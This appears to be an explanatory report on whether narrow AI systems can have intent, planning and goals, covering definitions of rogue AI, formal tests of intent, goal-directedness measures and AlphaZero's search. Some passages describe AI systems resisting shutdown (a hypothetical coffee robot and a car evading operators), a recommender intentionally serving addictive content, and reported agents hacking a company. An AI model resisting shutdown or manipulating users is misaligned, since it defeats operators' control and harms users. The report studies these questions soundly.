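# Whether narrow deep learning systems can have the intent, planning and goals that a rogue AI would need

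## Narrow systems, rogue AI and the capacities in dispute

A narrow AI system is built for a single task or closed domain, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, playing chess, steering a car or choosing the next video. A rogue AI pursues some aim against the will of its operators, possibly with catastrophic results. Discussion of rogue AI mostly concerns general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers never trained them for. People tend to rule out narrow systems early, on the ground that they have no intent, make no plans and set no goals. Those are three separate claims, and the truth of each depends a good deal on how "intent", "plan" or "goal" is defined.

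### How a deep network learns

The narrow systems discussed in this report are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The network takes in numbers that describe, for example, an image or a game position. Each layer transforms the output of the previous one, and the last layer produces an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Programmers don't write these features by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the network ends up with whatever features happened to reduce those mistakes. Strange behavior in a trained network therefore usually can't be traced to a faulty line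 of code.

What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers attached, such as a photograph with the word "dog", and the algorithm adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the answer. When the answers record what people did in each situation, researchers call this imitation learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no answer sheet. The system acts, its environment changes, and sooner or later a number comes back, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the usual definition: training aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Written out, that sum is

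r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ close to 1, a reward that lies many steps ahead still bears on what the system does now.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, Yann LeCun explains why it is hard to train a program to play games. The program has to play a whole game before anyone knows whether a sequence of moves was good. Training must then work backwards through the moves to assign credit, correcting the network's earlier estimates of how promising each position was. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

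Reinforcement learning (RL) attracts most of the suspicion in debates about rogue AI because developers specify a score, the reward, and training finds the behaviour that earns it. But the training algorithm's use of a reward doesn't establish that the finished network has anything like an aim of getting it, and networks may differ in this respect.

### What makes a system narrow

A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs a three-dimensional shape. It learned to do this mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured. It stops after producing an output, and that output does not affect the next input it receives.

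A Go program is different because each of its moves changes the position it will face on its next turn. But its world is tiny. Bengio and colleagues observe that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, and they credit the superhuman play of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo to practice games generated from those rules. A system that only imitated expert games could learn to play as well as the best humans, but no better.

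A driving policy turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and braking. Developers can train it on recordings of human drivers, with rewards in a simulator, or both. It acts in a loop, as the Go program does, but it has to respond to pedestrians, and nobody can write the rules of a city street on one page.

All three count as narrow, but they differ in whether the system acts at all, how much of the world its actions can affect, and whether training rewarded it for reaching an outcome. These differences will matter later, so calling a system narrow is a weak argument unless one knows which kind it is.

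The boundary between narrow and general systems is also unclear. LeCun calls the models that work well for proteins "really specialized", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems because people can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind or designing cyclic peptides. The two descriptions are compatible, because LeCun is referring to the models' domain and the report to the number of tasks within it. LeCun also denies that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence, on the grounds that evolution fitted ours to survival and a thirty-dollar gadget can beat us at chess.

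How a system became narrow may also matter. Developers can train a network from the start on a limited dataset, or they can distil it from a generalist by training it on the outputs of a larger, broader network. Two systems that do the same job could therefore contain quite different amounts of knowledge that the job doesn't require.

### Malfunction, misuse and rogue action

Suppose a self-driving car runs a stop sign and hits someone. If snow covered the sign and the network failed to recognise it, that is a malfunction, because the system did its job badly. If a person with access to the controls sent the car through the junction on purpose, that is misuse, and the aim behind the harm belongs to that person. The car has gone rogue only in a third case, which nobody has reported, where its policy had come to pursue an outcome its operators did not want and it ran the sign because stopping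 would have let them reach it and switch it off.

Malfunction, misuse and rogue AI need different responses. When engineers find a malfunction, such as a network misreading signs, they can retrain the network without it resisting. When someone misuses a system, the remedy is to deal with that person and secure the controls. A rogue system would be a different kind of problem because it would resist correction.

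Sources distinguish misuse, malfunction and rogue action differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it classes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, as a malfunction. That is reasonable if the test is whether a person meant the harm, but it puts the car that misses the sign in the same category as the car that evades its operators. Misuse and rogue action can also overlap. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio regards deliberate creation by someone who wants to destroy people as the fastest route to a rogue AI. He treats separately the cases in which a system becomes dangerous though nobody meant it to.

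### The claim that machines cannot go rogue

James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, makes the claim most bluntly in an article for the center: "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He points out that no one says a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign, and he thinks the same restraint should apply to AI in general. He takes intent to mean "a machine independently deciding to take an action to serve its own interests", and he holds that this has never happened. He also worries about liability, because a company that blames a rogue AI shifts the blame away from whoever programmed it.

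Lewis is surely right about the Tesla, but he concedes more than the slogan suggests. He writes that programs identify the course of action that best fulfils their objectives, and that they sometimes design that course and then write the code to carry it out. Many people would call that planning towards a goal, though Lewis denies that the goal is the machine's own.

The term "instructions" also fits ordinary software better than it fits a deep network, whose behaviour comes from training. The training objective and data could be called instructions in a broad sense, but an instruction to win at Go does not specify any of the moves, so having instructions in that sense does not rule out much.

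LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a more careful argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two happened to evolve together in humans. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not provide the goals. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They add that even among clever animals, dominance-seeking does not track intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males frequently fight.

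This argument is about where drives come from, and it does not depend on a system being narrow. If it is right, it also applies to a machine far more capable than any person. It could be wrong, perhaps because a system could come to protect itself as a means to some other end. Even then, the same might not be true of a chess program, which may have no way of representing its own survival. The claim about narrow systems therefore needs separate support. LeCun has since kept to the general view, telling Manyika that people will still be the boss of AI systems even when those systems are better than we are at solving individual problems.

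The claim resurfaced after reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli advised reporters against the phrase "go rogue". She cites guidance from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and draws a comparison with a child who had worked out a hotel's wifi password through pattern recognition and a great deal of motivation. Her advice is a sensible caution against hype, but the comparison is slightly awkward as an argument because the machines are supposed to lack motivation.

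None of these writers limits the claim to narrow systems. A claim about narrow systems alone is weaker, so it should be easier to defend, and it is worth testing on its own evidence.

### Yardsticks for agency

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, so ignorance of how neural networks work is unlikely to explain their disagreement about rogue AI. The disagreement comes partly from how they define terms, and Bengio has written down his definitions.

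In the 2023 essay, Bengio defines a *potentially rogue AI* as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition includes nothing about intent, plans, goals or operators. Taken literally, it would cover a narrow system with no goals if someone let it control something dangerous enough without supervision. That risk is worth worrying about, but it is closer to a catastrophic malfunction than to a system acting against its operators.

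Bengio's other definition is closer to the dispute. An *autonomous goal-directed intelligent entity* sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and can act accordingly. These may be subgoals of goals that humans provided. By this definition, a machine that devises steps towards a human objective is setting goals, but Lewis would say it is still carrying out instructions. The two could therefore agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it sets its own goals.

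Bengio's argument that AI could cause catastrophe depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. He argues that an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligent system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it avoids harming humanity. The argument does not apply to a Go program, and Bengio does not claim that it does.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues takes agency apart into three properties, each of them a matter of degree.

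- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to bring things about. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and yet have none.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal.
- *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and the ability to reason with what one knows.

They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The scenarios that concern them involve systems trying to achieve their goals without explicit malice, so it would not reassure them much to learn that machines have no interests of their own in Lewis's sense.

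Their example of a goal-directed system is a chess-playing AI, which qualifies because it "prefers winning to losing". A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not qualify if training scores it only on the probability it gave to the correct category. It would qualify if training counted one category double, because it would then have a preference. A language model that has learned only to predict human text does not qualify either, although developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards through further training.

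Under this definition, a driving policy that learned purely by copying human drivers would seem to have no goals, because it resembles the text-predicting language model. A policy that learned by reward in a simulator would have goals, even if the two drove identically. This result is odd, though perhaps right. It suggests that the definition depends heavily on a system's training history, and that it would be useful to look inside the network as well.

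On this account, a narrow system can have goals. A chess program is harmless because it can only make chess moves and knows about nothing except chess. The paper therefore treats narrow agents, including self-driving cars, as systems that people might operate safely if their capabilities are limited enough, though it mentions collusion between narrow systems as a remaining concern.

A finer scale grades goal-directed agency on six traits. A system can have a lot of one and hardly any of another.

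| Trait | What it involves | What a system with little of it might be like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system's picture of the world includes itself and the effects of its behaviour | A physics model with no place in it for the computer that runs it |
| Planning | It considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever splits a question into smaller questions |
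| Consequentialism | It selects among plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules, whatever comes of them |
| Scale | Effects far away in space and time influence its choice | A player for which nothing exists after the final move |
| Coherence | All its parts work towards the plan it rates highest | A collection of models that pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | It changes the plan when circumstances change | A machine that repeats a routine after the routine has stopped working |

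A pocket calculator probably has none of these capacities. Satellite navigation has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. A chess program that searches through possible continuations is strong on planning and consequentialism, and it adapts to every reply from its opponent, but only within the game. It has almost no scale, and it has no self-awareness unless training somehow produced a representation of the program itself, which would be of little use in the game.

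The same chess program is goal-directed according to Bengio and colleagues, has a small, uneven degree of agency on the six-trait scale, and has only instructions according to Lewis. Experiments can't settle which use of the word "goal" is correct, but they can show whether a network represents an outcome before acting, whether it compares possible futures, and what it pursues when the training objective and some other target differ. Those findings are relevant to risk however "goal" is defined.

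This report covers intent, planning and goals separately and in that order, then what else a system must represent and be able to do before it can act against an operator. It then covers the harms that narrow systems cause without any such plan, the effects of greater generality, and the place of narrow systems in risk evaluation and regulation.

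## Intent: when a network can be said to act for a reason

An agent acts with intent when bringing about some outcome is part of its reason for acting. A woman who waters her plants to make them grow intends the growth, but not the puddle on the windowsill, even if she foresaw it. James Lewis defined intent more narrowly, as a machine acting to serve its own interests, and it is hard to think of a machine that would qualify. But people often intend things on behalf of others. An accountant who restructures a company to lower its tax bill intends the lower bill, though the money isn't hers. A chess program might likewise act for a reason that its designers gave it.

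### Predicting a machine by its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard example was the chess-playing computer. Someone could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, but the calculation would take longer than the game. A programmer who knew the code could predict the move from the design. An ordinary opponent uses a much simpler method. She assumes that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and asks what a sensible player would do in its place. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, gives his criterion that a system is an intentional system if the stance predicts its behaviour successfully and most efficiently. Good chess computers meet this criterion, whether or not they "really" have purposes.

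That makes intent easy to attribute and partly dependent on who is doing the predicting. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes this further, starting from two of Dennett's cases, a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat regulating a room. It argues from results in reinforcement learning that whether such systems have agency depends on commitments the observer has made on other grounds, rather than being an invariant property that one could measure in them.

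A more practical difficulty is that the stance works so well on a chess computer partly because we know in advance what a chess computer is for. It would be much less useful for a network whose likely aims were a mystery, because almost any run of behaviour fits several aims. A program that keeps its pieces back might be trying to draw, trying to win slowly, or just playing badly. Bad play is also a problem because the stance involves expecting sensible moves, so our predictions will keep failing for a clumsy system that really is trying to achieve something.

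With narrow systems we usually have the background knowledge, or think we do, because we know what the developers rewarded. That is good evidence of what the trained network pursues, but not proof, because a network can learn to pursue something that only correlated with the reward in training. The difference may not show until circumstances change.

### Commitments and histories

Many philosophers think that intent has to be something in the agent, not just a convenient way for observers to describe its behaviour. Michael Bratman's version of this view ties intent to planning. When someone decides to fly to Lisbon in May, she stops weighing Lisbon against Porto and starts looking at flights. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract that criticises Bratman, identifies two of his claims that apply to this case: forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation,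 and it shifts the agent's reasoning from ends to means.

A typical chess program does nothing like this. It searches, moves, waits for the reply and searches again. It may keep some earlier calculations to save time, but nothing binds it to them, and if a better line turns up it drops the old one at no cost. By Bratman's standard it looks like a very good planner that never forms an intention. (Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, does have internal quantities that its designers call "intents", but the name settles nothing.)

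*Plans, Planning, and Intention* argues that Bratman is wrong about planning. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and it plans by simulating sequences of actions with that model. Researchers study this with two-stage choices, where the first choice affects which options are likely to appear at the second stage. First choices depend on those probabilities and on how rewarding the later options are. If planning is simulation of this kind, planning is itself deliberation. Simulating a trip to Lisbon already involves simulating flights, so the agent selects the end and the means together, and the intention forms no earlier than the plan.

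This seems a good argument against assuming that every planning agent follows Bratman's sequence. It is a weaker reason to credit such systems with intentions, since one could equally conclude that they plan without them. Bratman had in mind creatures with limited time, who must coordinate with other people and their own later selves, and who do better if they treat some questions as closed. A program that has time to start afresh at every move doesn't need to treat any question as closed.

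In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asks for less than Bratman does. He tries to distinguish the simplest agents from things that aren't agents at all by looking at how a system learned. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action when it comes from an internal state that tracks some feature of the environment, and when learning connected that state to the behaviour because the state tracks the feature. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

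AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets this criterion. After training, a pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserved the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but few people would call either an agent.

In Butlin's view, AlexNet can't do one thing for the sake of a later one, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. He contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN was so narrow that when it was trained on a new game, it lost its ability to play the old one.

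DQN learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the training algorithm moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward that has just arrived, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose that picking up a key earns nothing, but opening a door afterwards earns 10 points. At first only the estimate for opening the door rises. Once it has reached 10, and with γ at 0.9, picking up the key gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the key rises as well. The network comes to pick up the key because of what the key leads to.

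Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent if it produces outputs selectively as a result of learning, and if that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning an output's value for what comes later. A network that can no longer learn remains an agent, because its outputs still result from its earlier learning. A planner that only uses a model supplied by its programmers is not an agent, because it learned nothing. An old-fashioned chess program would presumably not be an agent for that reason, but a Go program trained on its own games would be. A network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move is not an agent either.

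Butlin accepts the verdict on copying, which is the same odd result that came up with the copied and reward-trained driving policies. In the copying network, instrumental value only explains why the training data look the way they do. For judging risk, though, a network's history is probably most useful as a clue to how it will behave. Two cars that would behave alike in every possible situation are equally dangerous however they were trained, but a car trained by copying and one trained by reward are unlikely to keep behaving alike on unfamiliar roads.

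Acting for reasons takes more than minimal agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes reinforcement learners as acting for reasons when they search forward through a model of their environment. DQN has no such model and simulates nothing before it acts, so it would be only a minimal agent. On this view, whether networks without a programmed search routine can act for reasons depends largely on whether they can learn to look ahead.

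### Making the outcome certain

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead ask what the agent would have preferred if the outcome had been certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. They leave out what lawyers call indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what a person intends.

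Ward and colleagues make the idea exact by representing the agent's situation as a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It contains chance variables, a decision and one or more utilities, which are numbers whose expected total the agent tries to maximize. The value of every variable except the decision is a function of its causes and of random factors from outside the diagram, which have fixed probabilities. A setting assigns a value to each of these factors. A setting and a policy together determine everything that happens. Ward and colleagues allow only one decision, but it can be the choice of a whole policy for playing a game.

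Their definition runs as follows. The agent follows policy π. REF(π) is a reference set of other policies that it could have followed, and O is a set of variables. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of O in setting e if these conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables **Y** that contains O (and may be no larger than O). Each variable Y in it has a set of settings w^Y, and e belongs to the set of settings of every variable in O.
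2. Some alternative policy π̂ in REF(π) satisfies E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(**Y**_π|W)], where W collects the sets w^Y.
3. No proper subset of **Y**, or of any w^Y, satisfies that inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the total utility the agent expects from the policy it follows, π. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the chosen settings, the variables in **Y** took the values they would have had under π. When the inequality holds, the alternative would be at least as good if those outcomes were guaranteed by other means, so securing them was the agent's reason for preferring π. The third condition excludes side effects. Without it, one could add Alice's car to the list of guaranteed outcomes and the inequality would still hold.

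**Y** can be larger than O because a single reason is sometimes too weak to motivate an action by itself. A donor might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but keep the money if any one of these reasons were missing. She intends all three outcomes, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter if that is only a side effect of giving.

In a small example, a recommender system can show each user comedy, drama or something addictive. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the system can tell them apart. Users watch if and only if the content matches their taste or is addictive. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Suppose the system shows everybody addictive content. We can compare this with the perverse alternative of showing each user the wrong genre.

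| Policy | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content for everyone | Watches | Watches | 1 |
| The wrong genre | Doesn't watch | Doesn't watch | 0 |
| The wrong genre, with watching guaranteed for comedy fans | Watches | Doesn't watch | 0.5 |
| The wrong genre, with watching guaranteed for both | Watches | Watches | 1 |

The alternative does as well only when both kinds of user are certain to watch, so the smallest set that works includes both settings. The recommender therefore intentionally causes both comedy fans and drama fans to watch.

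Whether a system has an intention under this definition depends on which alternative policies are in the reference set. A recommender that matched each user's taste would also score 1, even with no outcome guaranteed. If that were the only policy in the set, getting people to watch would be no reason to choose addictive content over it, so the system would not count as intending to get people to watch.

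Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, and the system counts this as watching. The recommender does not intend them to watch, because they would have "watched" whatever it showed them. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Ward and colleagues built on, wrongly gives the opposite result. If a sleeping user is the best possible outcome for the system, that definition implies that the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep, although it has no influence over whether they fall asleep.

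The definition also covers the steps toward an outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off before it finishes. If it carries out this plan, it intends every necessary step, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Such a path does not guarantee intent, because an arrow may stand for an influence too slight to affect the choice.

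All of this happens within the agent's own model of the world. In a well-known philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, and his driving caused the death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

### Reading intentions off behaviour

Nobody can currently look inside a trained network and read off a diagram of how it models the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. An outcome counts as intended if the system changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in the actual environment, and if no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have produced the change. They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions, which real systems meet only roughly, if at all. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the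 best policy after any change to its environment, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only for a strict gain in utility.

They apply the test to a narrow agent using other researchers' published results. CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version kept running to the end even when researchers put a coin directly in front of it. The coin was almost guaranteed and the policy did not change, so the agent did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin appeared in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

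This is a better result than the intentional stance could have given from ordinary play, because "it wants the coin" would have predicted both agents' behaviour well before anyone moved the coin. Ward and colleagues concede that they could not check every smaller set of outcomes, which the definition requires. But the first agent's behaviour does show that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end.

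The other tests used GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and changed the prompt instead of a game level. In one, a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended the user to seek medical help. In another, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept going when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", it steered towards "monkey" first and then moved on.

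The banana case is fairly persuasive because the apple serves as a control. In the aspirin case, the extra sentence also changes what good advice would be, so the new answer shows that the ambulance mattered, but not that getting one called was the reason for the first answer.

In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance, in which case it was more like the man who ran over his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the word "C-4" led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Its behaviour alone does not show which explanation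 is right.

The behavioural test is also very permissive. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may count any system that adapts when its environment changes as having intent. A thermostat would seem to pass, since it leaves the heating off in a room that is certain to be warm. A network that perfectly copied a reward-trained agent under every intervention would also pass wherever the original did, though Butlin would deny that it acts at all. The test is most informative when the system never encountered the intervention in training, because a memorised response is then less likely to explain the result.

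### Measuring goal-directedness

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system either has an intent or does not, but its behaviour can also point towards a goal more or less strongly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

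The hypothesis has to allow for incompetence, or only perfect players would count. So for every level of expected utility that is attainable, they take the most random policy that attains it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids building in further assumptions.) They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system, and compare its predictions with uniform guessing:

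MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ_D (log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

The maximum is over the policies just described, the sum is over the system's decisions D, Pa_D is what the system observes before deciding, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how rational the system is. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more reliably.

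Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. If it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325, while guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
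|---|---|
| Always | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The score falls steeply, from 0.69 to 0.37, for a mouse that errs one time in ten. The bottom row is correct, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to be doing so by accident as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could attach a minus sign to the score in such cases. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because evidence can build up over a longer task. Ten such choices in a row would allow a score of about 6.9.

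A standard objection to any measure of this kind is that every behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, we can define a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Even a falling rock maximises such a function, so we learn nothing about a system by calling it a utility maximiser. The objection is correct about utility functions in general.

MacDermott and colleagues reply by restricting what the utility function may depend on. The researcher chooses target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaves out the system's own actions. Consider a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, no utility function over cheese predicts its behaviour better than a coin toss, and it scores 0. This answers the objection, but it makes the score depend on which variable the researcher chooses.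 If the target is the mouse's final position, the same mouse scores the full 0.69. It may want to be on the left, but the score can't establish that. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues expect to learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The opposite error is also possible, since a system will look aimless if nobody measures what it is aiming at.

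Other properties of the measure are more reassuring. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect, which fits what Ward and colleagues prove about intent. And if all of a system's influence on a later outcome passes through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome as on the later one. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state must therefore be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This means that an investigator does not have to look far ahead, but also that the score does not distinguish a system's ultimate goals from the goals it pursues as a means to them.

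The experiments so far are tiny. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, a goal in one corner and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. When they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero, as it should. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal to up to four squares along each of two edges. The score for the official reward fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming. But when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

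Applying this to a large network would be much harder. The calculation may become intractable, and it requires running many policies in the system's environment. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside the network could eventually work better.

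### What a narrow agent can intend

The formal definition of intent requires neither consciousness nor ill will, so a narrow system can meet it. The recommender that shows addictive content does, and so does the CoinRun agent that goes wherever the coin is. Lewis could correctly reply that the interests being served are still the company's, but the definition applies regardless of whose interests an outcome serves.

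The test does limit what a system can intend. The system's decision must be able to affect the outcome, the outcome must make a difference to the system's utility, and the system must represent the outcome in some form. A chess program can intend to win a queen, and can intend a sacrifice as a means to that. It cannot intend to humiliate its opponent or to stop somebody from unplugging it, because its decision problem doesn't include people or plugs. The coffee robot intends to resist being switched off only because Ward and colleagues included the switch in its model when they set up the example.

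What a narrow system's decision problem leaves out limits what the system can intend, and narrow systems differ a lot in what is left out. A recommender's task is as narrow as a chess program's, but its decisions affect people. If its reward depends on what users watch next month, its decisions may affect that reward by changing users' tastes, so the system could intend to change them.

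## Planning: programmed search and look-ahead learned in training

A system can act for the sake of an outcome without planning, as the Atari-playing network DQN does. Before acting, a planner forms possible sequences of future actions, predicts where each would lead, and chooses based on those predictions.

Some narrow systems plan because programmers wrote a search procedure for them. Whether a network can learn to plan without one is much less obvious. Butlin's account of acting for reasons partly depends on the answer. So does oversight, because engineers can limit or remove a search procedure they wrote, but not one they don't know about.

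### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for every move, which is a first guess at which moves are worth playing, and a value, which estimates how the game will end.

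The network could simply play its most probable move. AlphaZero instead uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current position and branches into possible moves, replies, replies to those replies and so on. It grows by one position at a time, through repeated simulations. During training the program ran 800 simulations for each move it played. One simulation goes as follows:

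1. Select: the program starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree, taking the highest-scoring move each time, until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: the network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves available there.
4. Back up: the program returns along the path it took, and for every move on the path it adds one to the number of visits and includes the new value in the move's average.

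The score used in selection favours moves that have a high average value, a high probability and few visits so far. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses the same constants in board games:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × [c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

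Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. With c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, the part in square brackets rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits. Everything after Q(a) is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely visited.

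Suppose that after 25 simulations an imaginary chess position looks like this:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| King retreats | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The next simulation explores the knight sacrifice. Its average value is lower than the queen's capture, but the program has only tried it four times. Suppose this simulation ends in a position to which the network gives a value of 0, a certain loss. The sacrifice's average drops to (4 × 0.50 + 0) / 5 = 0.40 and its bonus to 0.32, for a score of 0.72. The queen's capture now has the higher score, 0.73, so the following simulation explores that move.

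After its simulations, AlphaZero in match play chooses the move with the most visits. This is planning on almost any definition, because the program forms sequences of moves, evaluates where they lead and acts on the result. Its search is also selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion program with a conventional search, while examining about 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

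The search also provides the training signal. After each game, the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), v is the value the network predicted, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and p is the network's own probabilities. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term pulls the network's first guesses towards the conclusions of the search. With enough training, the network should come to suggest immediately what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find.

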